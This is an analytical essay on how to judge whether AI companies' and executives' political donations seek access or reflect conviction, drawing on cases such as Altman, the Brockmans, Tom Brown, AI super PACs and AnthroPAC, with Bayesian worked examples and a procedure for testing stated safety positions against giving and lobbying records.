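The main objection to viewing contributions as an investment is that companies spend too little on them (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003). Corporate PACs often give less than the law allows, and their few hundred million dollars per election cycle are tiny compared with a farm bill worth many billions. If donations reliably bought policy, companies should give much more. Bombardini and Trebbi reply that PAC gifts are only one of many channels, and that totals omit the threats a company never has to carry out. They also point to Elon Musk, who spent about $288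 million on the 2024 election and then gained extraordinary influence in government. Neither argument can establish what a particular donor wanted.

### A checklist for individual donors

The findings suggest six questions to ask about any donor.

| Question | Answer that suggests access | Answer that suggests conviction |
|---|---|---|
| Did the recipient need the money? | No, the seat was safe or the election was over | Yes, the race was close |
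| What power does the recipient have? | A post that matters to the donor's business | Little or none |
| What do the recipients have in common? | They work on the same issue | They take the same side on it |
| What did the donor do when power changed hands? | Moved to the winners | Stayed with the losers |
| When did the giving start? | When the company needed something from government | Long before |
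| How large was the gift? | Enough for the recipient to notice | Enough to affect the result |

Many gifts are consistent with both motives. A donor seeking access and a donor acting on conviction would both have good reason to give to a committee chair who already agrees with them, so that gift is almost no evidence of motive. Gifts that only one motive explains well are more useful. Money for a powerful politician who opposes the donor's views suggests a bid for access, while money for an ally who has no power and is behind in the polls suggests conviction.

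The type of donor matters too. In terms of probability:

odds of access after seeing the gift = odds before × P(gift | access) / P(gift | conviction)

The last part is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the gift is under one motive than the other. Bonica's results can supply rough starting odds. Among Fortune 500 leaders, usefulness was the better explanation for 27 and ideology for 397, so the odds that the motive is access rather than ideology are about 1 to 15. For corporate PACs, the numbers were 680 and 111, which gives odds of about 6 to 1 in favour of access.

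Suppose, for illustration, that donors seeking access are five times as likely as donors acting from conviction to give to a relevant committee chair whose party they usually oppose. One such gift would raise the odds that an executive is seeking access to about 1 to 3, so conviction would still be the better guess. For a corporate PAC, the odds would rise to about 30 to 1. It would take several such gifts to change the conclusion about an executive, and gifts made at the same fundraiser shouldn't count as separate evidence.

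These starting odds leave out the many donors for whom Bonica's comparison was inconclusive, and AI founders may differ from the leaders of older companies. They are mainly a reminder that a gift from a PAC means something different from the same gift from a person.

### Inaugural funds

An inaugural gift can't help a candidate win, because the election is over. According to the Brennan Center's *Money in Politics Roundup* (2025), Google, Amazon, Meta and Nvidia each gave $1 million to President Trump's second inaugural fund, and Microsoft gave $750,000. Altman personally gave $1 million. The fund raised $245 million, more than double the previous record, set by Trump's first inauguration. Campaign Legal Center notes that Trump had dropped the usual practice of capping donations.

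The matching $1 million donations look more like a going rate than a measure of enthusiasm, since four companies with different leaders and interests would probably not have been equally enthusiastic. A company pays the going rate so that its absence from the list of donors doesn't stand out. Google also had a specific reason to want the new administration's goodwill, because it was asking for exemptions that would let it train AI models on copyrighted material.

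A useful check would be to compare each donor's gift to Trump's inaugural fund with what it gave to Joe Biden's in 2021. A company that gave both presidents similar amounts was probably following custom. One that gave much more to Trump either preferred him or thought his goodwill was more valuable. To tell which, an investigator would need to look at the donor's gifts before the election, when Trump could still have lost.

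### The Brockmans and MAGA Inc.

Greg and Anna Brockman's $25 million for MAGA Inc. is much larger than any of these inaugural gifts and much harder to interpret. The couple gave it after the 2024 election, to a group supporting a president who cannot run again. The Brennan Center reports that MAGA Inc. raised about $200 million in the eight months after Trump's victory, almost all from donors of $1 million or more. Before these gifts and their pledge to Leading the Future, the Brockmans had never given to political causes on a similar scale.

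That looks like a bid for access on most of the checklist. The recipient's cause had already won, the president had great power over AI policy, and the donors had shown little interest in funding politics before. OpenAI also had a lot at stake in Washington. It had hired many lobbyists after Trump's election and had spent over $1.7 million on federal lobbying from January to June 2025, almost as much as in all of 2024.

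But the Brockmans may also have given out of conviction. On his first day back in office, Trump rescinded Biden's rules on preventing harm from AI, and in July 2025 the administration published a plan with more than 90 federal actions, many of them intended to help the American AI industry. Someone who believed that AI would do enormous good, and that regulation would delay it, could support Trump for that reason. The couple's gift of the same size to Leading the Future fits this explanation. MAGA Inc. also spent heavily in the final weeks of the midterms, so its donors could have hoped to affect who controlled Congress.

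The Brockmans' gifts under a future president who wanted stricter AI rules would be better evidence of their motives. If they gave a similar sum to that president's super PAC, access would be the obvious explanation, whereas funding the opposition would suggest that their earlier gift came from conviction. Until then, the MAGA Inc. gift is good evidence that they wanted Trump either to succeed or to think well of them, but weak evidence of which.

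### Sam Altman's new recipients

Altman's longer record makes a change easier to see. The Brennan Center describes him as a registered Democrat who gave mainly to liberal and progressive candidates, including six-figure sums to support Biden in 2020 and Democrats in the Senate. Those large gifts went to one side before the elections, as the conviction model predicts.

In October 2024, Altman gave $3,300, then the legal maximum per election, to each of two Republican senators, Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn. The inaugural gift followed. A week before the inauguration, Tools for Humanity, another company Altman co-founded, gave $5 million to MAGA Inc. This is the company's only disclosed federal contribution. OpenAI did not make that gift, but Altman's role at Tools for Humanity makes it relevant to his motives.

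The 2025 recipients all had a hand in AI policy:

- Brett Guthrie, a Republican, chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee and wants to override state AI laws.
- Thom Tillis, a Republican, was the only senator who did not vote to remove the ban on state AI laws from the budget bill.
- Mike Rounds, a Republican, belongs to the Senate's bipartisan working group on AI.
- Darin LaHood, a Republican House member, has supported measures against Chinese companies that compete with American AI firms.

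Altman also reportedly hosted a fundraiser in March 2025 for Warner, a Democrat who has promoted both investment in AI and its regulation. These politicians all have influence over AI but have no common position on whether states should regulate it. That, along with the timing and size of the inaugural gift, makes access the better explanation for Altman's recent giving.

Altman's gifts to Cruz and Blackburn came a month before the election, so they can't have been a reaction to Trump's victory, although a careful donor might have prepared for one. They are also poor evidence of Altman's views on preemption, because the Senate had not yet considered the ban on state laws, and when it did, both senators voted to remove it. Guthrie and Tillis, by contrast, took the industry's side, so Altman could have supported them out of agreement.

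Altman may also have changed his mind about the parties. A former Democrat who had come to prefer Republican technology policy would show a similar break in the donation records, but would have less reason to raise money for Warner. Someone with Altman's wealth could also have spent far more supporting Republican candidates through super PACs. The maximum gift to a campaign is enough for a friendly introduction but won't decide many elections.

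### Tom Brown's Republican gifts

Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, also shifted his giving toward Republicans, though he had a much shorter record of donations. Shultz (2026), in *Anthropic's Billionaire Co-Founder Completes Conservative Rebrand*, found three earlier federal donations, all to candidates who sought office as Democrats. Brown gave $35 to Bernie Sanders in 2016, $250 to a House candidate in Virginia in 2021, and $2,900 in 2022 to Carrick Flynn, a House candidate in Oregon with wealthy supporters in the effective altruism movement. In 2026 he gave $250,000 to the Republican Senate Leadership Fund.

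The change coincided with Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which announced in late February that it was designating the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued in March. In April Brown's wife, the entrepreneur Michelle Valentine, began giving to Republicans, making more than half a dozen gifts at the legal maximum. Shultz found no earlier federal donations from her. Brown had meanwhile become one of Anthropic's main contacts with the White House.

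Shultz also cites a Wall Street Journal profile, which reported that the couple privately called themselves allies of the Republican Party and wanted "to establish relationships in Washington". That is close to a stated access motive, although the profile's sources are unnamed. The couple had also bought a house in Washington.

Shultz later found in state records that Brown had given $5,300 to Blackburn's campaign for governor of Tennessee. Other Anthropic executives and employees had given to her in late June, when she was in a tight primary. Brown's donation arrived on 7 September, a month after she had won the nomination, and Shultz considered her certain to win in November. A donor acting from conviction would have helped her more by giving in June, but a September donation could still help someone build good relations with the next governor of a state that welcomes data centres.

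One gift is harder to explain as a bid for access. Someone who appears to be Brown gave $25,000 to Project Red TX, which recruits Republicans for county offices in Texas. The form lists the donor as an Anthropic engineer named Thomas B. Brown with a San Francisco postcode, and Shultz could find nobody else who matched. County officials in Texas have little influence over the Pentagon or federal AI law, so a donor who wanted only access in Washington had more obvious places to give. But those officials may matter to companies that want to build data centres, and Republican organisers may notice who helps them.

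Brown's wealth also limits what the gifts can reveal. Shultz reports that Brown is worth an estimated $15.5 billion, so the $250,000 gift is equivalent to about $1.60 for someone with $100,000. Giving it did not require strong convictions, or even a firm belief that it would help Anthropic. The timing of most of the 2026 gifts makes access the more likely motive. The records cannot rule out that Brown became a Republican during the same months, perhaps partly from spending so much time with Republicans.

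### What the 5 percent figure measures

Super PAC spending is easier to trace than personal gifts because super PACs report which race each expenditure was meant to influence. In late October, Sledge reported that only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. That figure does not by itself show that the other 95 percent went to safe seats, or that the networks mainly wanted access.

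Most of the other money was spent in primaries. The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026) puts the two main networks' spending at $50.7 million in the primaries and $8.5 million in the general election. Sledge found that most of the primary money went to races where the outcome was in doubt, including $21.3 million for and against Bores. Five percent of the combined $59.2 million is about $3 million, or roughly 35 percent of what the networks had spent on the general election.

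The figures for Leading the Future alone are consistent with this. Bot Mutiny, summarising Sledge's analysis, reports that the network had spent $7.4 million on general election races by 26 October, 31 percent of it on competitive ones. So more than two thirds of the money had gone to candidates who were likely to win anyway.

By 26 October, the network had entered only one competitive race, spending about $2.3 million, or 31 percent of its spending to that point, on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina. Stan reports that it eventually spent about $10 million on the general election, almost half of it ($4.8 million) for Graham, who lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews. The network therefore seems to have spent about $2.5 million more on her in the last week or so, nearly all of its spending in that period.

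Investigators should also judge each primary by how close the primary itself was. Bores's district is so Democratic that the winner of the June primary was almost certain to go to Congress. Coding the district by its general election rating would count the most expensive fight of the year as safe-seat spending. A donor with strong views on AI has good reason to concentrate on such primaries, because they often decide who wins the seat and the donor can choose between candidates of the same party without affecting which party controls Congress.

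White (2026) found in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* that nearly three quarters of the crypto and AI industries' combined money went to competitive races. In *Election results*, White counts a general election race as competitive if forecasters rate it a toss-up or leaning to one side. Crypto spent far more than AI in competitive races, including $64 million on the Ohio Senate race, so the combined figure doesn't contradict Sledge's.

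### Why the networks chose safe seats

Matt Sledge suggested on The Intercept's podcast that the networks may want access, in the form of "a few friends in Congress" who can stop regulation. Leading the Future doesn't seem to have chosen candidates for their general ideology. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes an advertisement from the network's Democratic arm praising a Utah candidate who "fought back against MAGA", while another AI-funded advertisement called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". The network could still have chosen both for their views on AI.

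Other observers think the networks were afraid of voters. The public had turned against data centres during 2026, and opponents could use AI money as a campaign issue. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) cites Doug Fiefia, a Republican who won a state Senate race in Utah after criticising AI super PACs. In South Carolina, Andrews called her opponent "Data Center Darline". According to Bot Mutiny, a poll of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio found that about three quarters would be less likely to support a candidate they knew had received help from an AI super PAC. Guardrails Alliance, a rival of Leading the Future, commissioned the poll, and many voters never learn who paid for an advertisement. Even so, a campaign in a close race might reasonably avoid a risk that a candidate 30 points ahead can take.

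Super PACs may also back candidates who are almost sure to win in order to improve their own records. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, says this is a regular strategy of Fairshake, the crypto network on which Leading the Future modelled itself. Fairshake's side won all 74 races in which it backed a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. The combined record looks impressive and may frighten other politicians, while the spending rewards members of Congress who have been loyal to the industry.

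Fear of a voter backlash explains why a network would stay out of close races, but not why it would spend millions in safe ones when it could keep the money. The spending in safe seats needs a further explanation, such as seeking access, rewarding allies or improving its win rate. Leading the Future finished the campaign with just over $20 million unspent, about twice what it had spent on the general election. That fits a fear of backlash, or a wish to save for later. More than one of these motives could have been at work.

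### Evidence that could separate access from fear

A good first test is whether the network's safe-seat recipients are unusually likely to sit on the committees that handle AI bills. Suppose a tenth of all members in safe seats sit on them. If half of the recipients do, access is a strong explanation. If only a tenth do, the network may have mainly chosen seats where its money could do no harm. The comparison should leave out members who were already outspoken allies, because a conviction donor would want to help them too.

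Planning documents would also help. In April 2026 Axios reported that AI super PACs were "laying the groundwork for competitive races", and in July it expected that their biggest spending might still be ahead. These reports suggest a change of plan, which fits fear better than a strategy of seeking access from the start. But some of the groundwork may have been for primaries. Cancelled ad bookings in close November races would be much stronger evidence, especially if the cancellations followed bad polls or requests from candidates to stay away.

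If the network feared voters, it should have avoided close races where data centres were a prominent issue and been more willing to enter others. Yet the one general election candidate it spent heavily to support was Graham, who was under attack from an opponent over data centres, so fear clearly did not control every decision. Graham was also a sitting senator in trouble, and rescuing an incumbent could earn a great deal of gratitude.

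Fairshake used much the same method but did not face the same public anger over data centres. It spent $58.6 million on three close general election races that it lost, so the method does not require a super PAC to avoid such races. That supports the idea that something about AI made Leading the Future more cautious. The comparison is imperfect because Fairshake had more money and was trying to stop Sherrod Brown, an old opponent, from returning to the Senate.

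Public First is a less helpful comparison. It began spending on the general election only a few days before 26 October and had spent just $1.1 million by that date, although its call for stricter rules was more popular. It may have worried that voters would dislike any AI money, but it may also have had less left after spending about $15 million supporting Bores.

*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress, so the best test of whether AI donors are seeking access or acting from conviction is still to come. If Leading the Future and its donors want access, they should soon start giving to the new Democratic committee chairs, including some who campaigned against the AI industry. Corporate PACs shifted towards Democrats in much this way after the 2006 elections, while company leaders became more loyal to Republicans. If fear of voters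 was the main restraint, the network should become bolder after the election, then pull back again as close races approach in 2028. The post-election reports cover less than three weeks after the vote, so the year-end reports, due on 31 January, will probably be the first to show much of this.

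## What giving to both parties signals

Corporate PACs that give to both Democrats and Republicans in the same election often want access, since a donor who cared which party won would choose one. But a donor who cares about one issue and has allies on it in both parties can have a similar giving record, as can a company whose employees disagree politically.

### Forms of split giving

A donor who funds both candidates in one race is the easiest case to interpret. Equal gifts to opponents cancel out, so the donor can't have expected them to change the result, but each candidate now has a reason to return the donor's calls. More commonly, a donor backs likely winners from both parties in different races, which also suggests the donor wants access. A donor who gives to whichever party holds power may look loyal to one party in any single year, and only a longer record shows the donor switching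 parties.

Single-issue donors have a practical reason to support both parties. A law that overrides state AI rules needs a majority in the House and usually 60 votes in the Senate, more than either party holds. A donor who badly wants to pass or block such a law will look for allies in either party.

| Form | What it usually signals | What else could produce it | Fact that helps decide |
|---|---|---|---|
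| Both candidates in one race | Access to whoever wins | A change of mind, or a favour to a friend | The dates, since gifts made close together suggest access |
| Likely winners in both parties | Access | Allies who happen to hold safe seats, or a wish for a good win rate | Whether the recipients agree on the donor's issue |
| Whichever party holds power | Access | Pressure from the new majority, or a real change of views | Whether the donor switches back when power does |
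| Allies on one issue in both parties | Conviction on that issue | Access to the few legislators who handle it | Whether the donor also opposes powerful people on the other side |
| Donors pooled under one employer | Nothing about any single donor | Individuals who really do split their gifts | Each donor's own party share |

### Splits that no donor made

Pooling the gifts of Anthropic's employees easily creates a split between the parties. Transformer lists gifts from them totaling about $780,000 to seven candidates for Congress, all Democrats. Adding Tom Brown's $250,000 gift to the Senate Leadership Fund makes the total 24 percent Republican, though Brown gave the entire Republican share.

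The same list includes $63,000 for Mallory McMorrow and $28,600 for Abdul El-Sayed, who were rivals in Michigan's Democratic primary for the Senate. A search by employer would show Anthropic employees giving to both candidates. If different employees gave to each candidate, none of them was hedging.

An investigator can measure how much of a split is real. Let p be the Republican share of all the money, pᵢ the Republican share of donor i's gifts, and wᵢ donor i's share of the total. Then:

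p(1 - p) = Σᵢ wᵢpᵢ(1 - pᵢ) + Σᵢ wᵢ(pᵢ - p)²

The left side measures how mixed the pool is, from 0 when all the money went to one party to 0.25 when it was split evenly. On the right, the first sum measures how much individual donors split their own giving, and the second measures how much donors differ from one another. In the example with Brown, the left side is about 0.18 and the first sum is zero, so the split comes entirely from pooling donors who each gave to only one party. If every donor had given 24 percent of their money to Republicans, the left side would be the same and the second sum would be zero.

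A corporate PAC also pools employees' money, but one group decides where it goes, so the split between parties is a choice and the PAC counts as a single donor.

### When the majority changes

The best evidence that corporate PACs give to whichever party holds power comes from years when control of Congress changed. Many members stay in office with much the same views, but those in the new majority have more influence over legislation. Donors who care mainly about members' views have little reason to change their giving.

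*How Much Is Majority Status in the U.S. Congress Worth* (Cox and Magar, 1999) uses changes in party control, such as the Republican takeover of the House after the 1994 elections, to estimate how much being in the majority helps members raise money. After controlling for other factors that affect fundraising, including committee assignments and voting records, it estimates that majority status was worth about $36,000 per House member in contributions from corporate and trade association PACs. In the Senate, the value was larger in dollars but smaller as a share of what senators raised.

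The estimate does not prove that the PACs shifted their giving to Republicans willingly. Cox and Magar cite a 1997 Los Angeles Times article headlined "PACs Felt Heavy Republican Pressure to Donate". Business groups may also have preferred Republicans before 1994 and given to Democrats only because Democrats ran the House. In that case, the new Republican majority let them serve both their convictions and their interests.

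The change in 2006 went the other way. Bonica's figures show that corporate PACs went from giving 65 percent to Republicans to splitting about evenly once Democrats controlled Congress, which is hard to explain by a preference for Republicans. But a donor who cared only about who ran Congress might have given Democrats well over half. The PACs may have kept some sympathy for Republicans, or taken into account that a Republican was still president.

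The 2026 elections produced the same combination. *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (Mesa, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 54 Senate seats and, by an Associated Press estimate, about 255 House seats. Raw Story's *Trump's corporate allies are digging an escape tunnel* (2026) describes lobbyists trying to win over the new majority without provoking President Trump. Companies that want access now have good reason to support both parties, so an even split in 2027 would be unsurprising. It will be more informative to compare each donor's split between the parties with its own earlier split.

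### The Fairshake model

Leading the Future and Public First each have one super PAC for Democratic races and one for Republican races. Leading the Future took this structure from Fairshake, the crypto industry's network, and Public First adopted a similar one, so the split isn't necessarily hedging. Bloomberg Government's *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto’s Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected* (2026) reports that the structure appealed because of crypto's success in the 2024 elections.

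Fairshake's lead committee gives money to Defend American Jobs, which works in Republican races, and Protect Progress, which works in Democratic ones. Citation Needed's *FairShake* says all three rely mainly on the crypto companies Coinbase and Ripple and on Andreessen Horowitz. The committees pursue a single issue, though their ads typically don't mention it.

A network with the same aims in both parties still has good reasons to use a separate committee for each. Shanna Ports, a lawyer at Campaign Legal Center, told The Intercept's *Who's Spending in Your Congressional Election* (2026) that Republican voters are less likely to trust a message from a group that supports Democrats, and vice versa. Separate committees also attract donors who will fund only one party, and they make it harder for voters to see where the money comes from.

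Fairshake supports both parties but has not been neutral between them. In 2024 it spent heavily to help the Republican Bernie Moreno unseat Senator Sherrod Brown in Ohio. Ron Conway, a major Democratic donor who had given to Protect Progress, broke with the network over that race. Brown said noticeably less about crypto when he ran again in 2026, but Fairshake still spent $19.7 million against him and $36.9 million for his opponent, Jon Husted. That spending suggests Fairshake may have wanted more than a hearing.

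Crypto donors with a strong party preference could give to a partisan PAC. The Winklevoss twins, who founded the exchange Gemini, gave millions of dollars' worth of bitcoin to one that openly opposes the Democratic Party. Donors who chose Fairshake instead probably cared more about crypto policy than about which party won, but they could also have wanted access to politicians.

### What the two arms did with the money

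Citation Needed tracks how each network divided its spending in the 2026 elections.

| Spending | Fairshake | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|---|
| For Democrats | $30.5 million (20%) | $10.6 million (28%) | $15.6 million (67%) |
| For Republicans | $74.8 million (48%) | $18.8 million (50%) | $6.5 million (28%) |
| Against Democrats | $35.7 million (23%) | $8.2 million (22%) | $0 |
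| Against Republicans | $0 | $0 | $0.8 million (4%) |

Fairshake spent most of the rest of its money opposing Dan Osborn, an independent running for the Senate in Nebraska. Apart from that, Leading the Future's proportions are very close to Fairshake's.

Taken alone, the transfers within Leading the Future look like an almost perfect hedge between the parties. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* shows that each party's arm received its first $10 million in two payments of $5 million, on 15 December 2025 and 24 February 2026. Axios reported that each arm received another $10 million in the second quarter.

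The arms spent their money very differently. Transformer's *Think Big* shows that the Democratic arm spent $8.16 million, 43 percent of its total, opposing Alex Bores and the rest supporting 16 other Democrats. The network spent nothing against Republicans, and 64 percent of its spending in support of candidates went to Republicans. It may have favoured them because they controlled Congress at the time, or because it believed they were more likely to vote for preemption.

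Leading the Future says it supports members of either party who are committed to a national framework for AI. NOTUS (2026) calls that phrase a euphemism for stopping states from enforcing their own AI laws. If the group chooses candidates on that basis, some of its choices are odd. *AI Super PACs Are Unleashing Millions to Tilt Primaries in Their Favor* (Shaw, 2026) reports that Think Big spent about $290,000 supporting Yvette Clarke, a New York Democrat who has proposed new rules for AI systems used in housing, employment and credit. Clarke may accept federal preemption if it comes with rules like those. The network may also have wanted a friendly relationship with an incumbent who works on AI.

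Think Big also endorsed Josh Gottheimer, the New Jersey Democrat whom Public First Action praised in its advertising. Either at least one of the networks had a reason to support him other than his position on AI, or his position was vague enough to satisfy both.

Public First's party split depends almost entirely on one candidate. It spent $13.2 million supporting Bores, more than half its total. Two-thirds of its overall spending supported Democrats, but excluding that race, it spent about $2.4 million for Democrats and $6.5 million for Republicans, making the rest nearly three-quarters Republican. These figures may be incomplete, because Transformer puts the Democratic arm's spending at $18.5 million by 1 December, compared with $16 million in Citation Needed's count.

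In North Carolina, the same arm spent $1.6 million to help an incumbent, Valerie Foushee, who narrowly beat Nida Allam. Helping an incumbent is consistent with seeking access. Allam had supported a pause in building data centres, but that is a separate position from supporting safeguards on AI models, so backing her opponent doesn't necessarily conflict with wanting stricter AI rules. Allam told The Intercept that she thought Public First had split its arms by party to avoid criticism over mixing Democratic and Republican donors. The network's spokesperson said the super PACs were "aligned" but operated independently.

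The split between the parties also reflects the networks' choices more than those of some donors. Conway gave only to Think Big, and Joe Lonsdale's company gave only to American Mission, so neither was hedging. The Brockmans, Andreessen and Horowitz gave to the lead committee knowing that it would fund candidates of both parties, so it is fairer to treat the split as their choice.

### Whom AnthroPAC has funded

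Anthropic's corporate PAC promised in April to support candidates of both parties, and it has a bipartisan board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic files to create PAC aiming to back candidates from both parties*. By 1 December, the PAC had given $104,000 to 43 Republican candidates and $94,250 to 38 Democrats, according to Transformer's *AnthroPAC*.

Even that slight Republican lean may not reflect a preference for Republicans, because some Democrats refuse money from corporate PACs, which can leave a company's PAC with more Republican recipients. However, Kalra (2026), in *How Corporate PAC Money Gets to Democrats Who Swore It Off*, found that swing-district candidates who had pledged to refuse corporate PAC money were still benefiting from it.

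AnthroPAC's choice of recipients reveals more than the party totals. Eighteen recipients were senators whose seats were not up for election until 2028 or 2030, so the $55,000 they received, more than a quarter of the money, could not have affected who won in November. The PAC also gave to both the chair and the most senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce, Foreign Affairs and Intelligence committees and on the Senate Intelligence Committee. It was therefore on good terms with these committees' leaders whichever party won.

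AnthroPAC gave to both parties' Senate and House committees. On 6 August it gave $15,000 each to the committees that work to elect Democratic and Republican senators. According to Bombardini and Trebbi, that is the most a corporate PAC can give a party committee in a year. AnthroPAC had already given to the Republicans' House committee in June, and it later gave to the Democrats' House committee. It didn't fund both candidates in any one race, but it came close by giving $2,500 to Husted, whom the Democratic Senate committee was trying to defeat.

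The recipients have no common position on AI. They include Brett Guthrie, who wants to override state AI laws, and Nathaniel Moran, who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. Robert Menendez and Jimmy Panetta received money from AnthroPAC and about $600,000 each in support from Think Big. By contrast, Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group that favours AI regulation, put $2.5 million into ads against Husted and another Republican senator (Gold, 2026, *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans*).

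Access to lawmakers is by far the best explanation for giving to both parties, as it is for most corporate PACs. But the donations don't show what Anthropic's lobbyists ask for once they have a meeting, because they would look the same whether the lobbyists argued for stricter safety rules or against them.

The company's employees gave differently when they chose the recipients themselves. Their three favourite candidates were Bores, Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who together received about $657,000, and none of them appears on AnthroPAC's list. Bores's absence probably means little, because the PAC's earliest dated transfers to other committees are from 29 June, after he had lost his primary. One employee, Jan Leike, gave the maximum of $5,000 to AnthroPAC and $500,000 to Public First's super PACs. It would be a mistake to infer his politics from AnthroPAC's list or to treat his other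 gifts as evidence of the PAC's purpose.

### A worked example

Bayes' rule can show how much a party split should change an investigator's mind. All the probabilities in this example are invented.

Suppose a donor is equally likely to want access or to have a strong commitment on one issue, here AI regulation. Donors who want access split their giving between the parties 80 percent of the time. Donors committed to the issue do so 60 percent of the time, because they need allies in both parties. After seeing a split, the probability that the donor wants access is:

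(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.57

That is barely better than a coin toss. The investigator has learned very little, because both kinds of donor often split their giving.

Now suppose the same donor pays for a campaign to defeat the author of an AI law. Donors who want access rarely risk this. Say the probability is 5 percent for them and 40 percent for donors committed to the issue. The probability of access becomes:

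(0.57 × 0.05) / (0.57 × 0.05 + 0.43 × 0.4) = 0.14

The attack is far stronger evidence about motive than the split because it is eight times as likely under one motive as under the other. The ratio for the split was only 1.33.

The answer depends on the invented figures, and the 5 percent is the least certain. Bores was a state legislator with strong opponents, so attacking him was less risky than attacking a committee chair in Congress. If donors seeking access would attack him 20 percent of the time, the probability that access was the motive would be 40 percent. The calculation also treats the split and the attack as independent evidence, but Leading the Future copied both its two-party structure and its habit of punishing opponents from Fairshake, so seeing one should have made the other less surprising.

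Evidence that a donor wants access can raise the estimate again. Suppose donors who want access are two and a half times as likely as issue donors to support an incumbent like Clarke, who has proposed AI rules. Support for her would then raise the probability that the donor wants access from 14 to 29 percent.

Leading the Future's attack on Bores is evidence that the group cared about policy, but it doesn't show why. An investor who expects state AI laws to reduce profits has as much reason to oppose him as someone who sincerely believes those laws would hold back useful technology.

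Public First spent very little on attacks, but its support for Bores is similar evidence. He had no power in Congress, faced millions of dollars in hostile advertising, and had a good chance of losing, which he did. Public First spent $13.2 million supporting him, more than Think Big spent supporting 16 Democrats.

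## Testing stated safety positions against the money

A donor's motive is often impossible to establish, but an investigator has a better chance of determining whether the donations fit the donor's stated positions. A consistency check compares a stated position with the giving it predicts and scores the result as consistent, inconsistent or silent. The main danger is hindsight, because a developer with dozens of donations on file will have some that fit its statements and some that conflict with them. An investigator who reads the donations first can therefore make almost any statement look sincere or false.

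### The procedure

1. Record each statement with its date, speaker and exact wording. Testimony to Congress deserves more weight than a remark on a podcast, and nobody should judge a 2026 gift by a position the firm dropped in 2024.
2. Turn the statement into a prediction about giving that could turn out to be wrong.
3. Choose the attribution rule, code the recipients and set the threshold for a match, all before looking at who received the money.
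4. Ask what a firm with the opposite preference would have done. If it would have made the same gifts, they are no evidence either way.
5. Score the statement. "Silent" covers a firm that gave nothing relevant and also a firm whose gifts fit either preference.
6. Compare the score with the firm's lobbying filings and its positions on particular bills.
7. Send the firm the result, ask for a reply and publish the reply with the score.

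The most useful step in the test is to ask whether a firm with the opposite position on safety would have made the same gift. This rules out gifts that any developer seeking access might make, such as those to committee chairs.

InfluenceMap, a think tank that studies corporate lobbying on climate change, has run a check like this for years. Its *LobbyMap Methodology* describes how analysts score about 600 companies from 0 (full opposition to climate policy) to 100 (full support). They compare each company's lobbying with external benchmarks so that they don't have to decide for themselves what good policy is. The benchmarks are mainly policies that the UN's climate science panel has linked to limiting warming to 1.5°C. The analysts score a company's trade associations separately, and enter "n/a" where the evidence is thin. They discuss the scores with more than 200 companies and associations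 a year.

AI policy has no equivalent of the UN panel whose recommendations both camps accept, so a firm's giving has to be judged against its own statements or the text of a particular bill. This narrower test can show whether a developer funds the policies it says it wants, but not whether those policies are right. InfluenceMap uses evidence up to five years old, giving recent items more weight. The window for AI firms should be shorter because their positions can change quickly. OpenAI, for example, changed its position on AI liability in Illinois within a single legislative session.

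### A statement that could fail

If a developer says, "We support thoughtful regulation," its donations are a poor test of that claim, because nearly every candidate would say they support thoughtful regulation too. If 95 percent of them do, a developer that hated all regulation and picked candidates at random would still give about 95 percent of its gifts to candidates who say they support it. The developer could explain away the rest by saying that the rules those candidates opposed weren't thoughtful.

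Leading the Future's promise to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" is just as hard to test, because the network decides which policies those are, so no donation could contradict the promise.

"We support third-party audits" is much easier to test, because an audit is a specific process in which an outside body examines a developer's models or safety practices and reports what it finds. But a firm that says this could welcome voluntary audits and fight mandatory ones, so the investigator should ask which it means. If the firm won't answer, the investigator can infer very little from the statement about which legislation the firm would support.

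Suppose the firm confirms that it wants a federal law requiring audits, and 150 members of Congress have a known position on such a law, 60 of them in favor. The firm's PAC gave to 30 of the 150. If its choices were unrelated to members' positions on audits, about 12 of the 30 would be supporters, and the number would nearly always fall between 7 and 17. The investigator can therefore announce in advance that 18 or more supporters will count as consistent with the firm's stated position, 6 or fewer as inconsistent, and anything in between as inconclusive.

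The members also need to be alike in other ways. If most committee chairs oppose audits, a PAC that gives to chairs purely for access will look hostile to audits. Comparing recipients with other members of similar rank would reduce this problem.

### Lobbying records as a cross-check

Donations are a small part of what most large companies do to influence policy. Campaign spending was the smallest of the five channels that Bombardini and Trebbi measured for S&P 500 companies, well behind lobbying. A developer could fund supporters of an audit bill while its lobbyists worked to weaken it.

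Federal lobbyists must file quarterly reports that anyone can search. In *Generative Influence*, a report for the advocacy group Public Citizen, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) searched five years of filings for mentions of AI, autonomous vehicles and data centres. They found 3,570 people lobbying on these issues in 2025, about a quarter of all federal lobbyists, up from 1,332 in 2022. Microsoft had 63 of them, Meta 55, Google 45 and Andreessen Horowitz 42, though most also worked on other subjects. An investigator can also search one developer's filings for a bill's name or number. Keyword searches miss some lobbying because a filing that mentions only "energy infrastructure" may be about data centres.

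A more serious weakness of the filings is that they omit the position the lobbyist argued for and the names of the people the lobbyist contacted. If a filing shows that a developer lobbied on an audit bill, the investigator still has to use other sources to find out whether it supported or opposed the bill, such as letters to committees, testimony, public endorsements and comments on proposed regulations. Some influence never appears in the filings, because people who spend less than 20 percent of their time lobbying for a client don't have to register. Bombardini and Trebbi give the example of the former senator Tom Daschle, who joined a lobbying firm in 2005 as a "special policy adviser".

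AI firms also lobby through trade associations. OpenAI and Anthropic both belong to the Data Center Coalition, which hired lobbyists to approach the White House in 2025. A member may disagree with its association on some issues, so the association's positions belong in a separate column from the member's own, as in InfluenceMap's scores.

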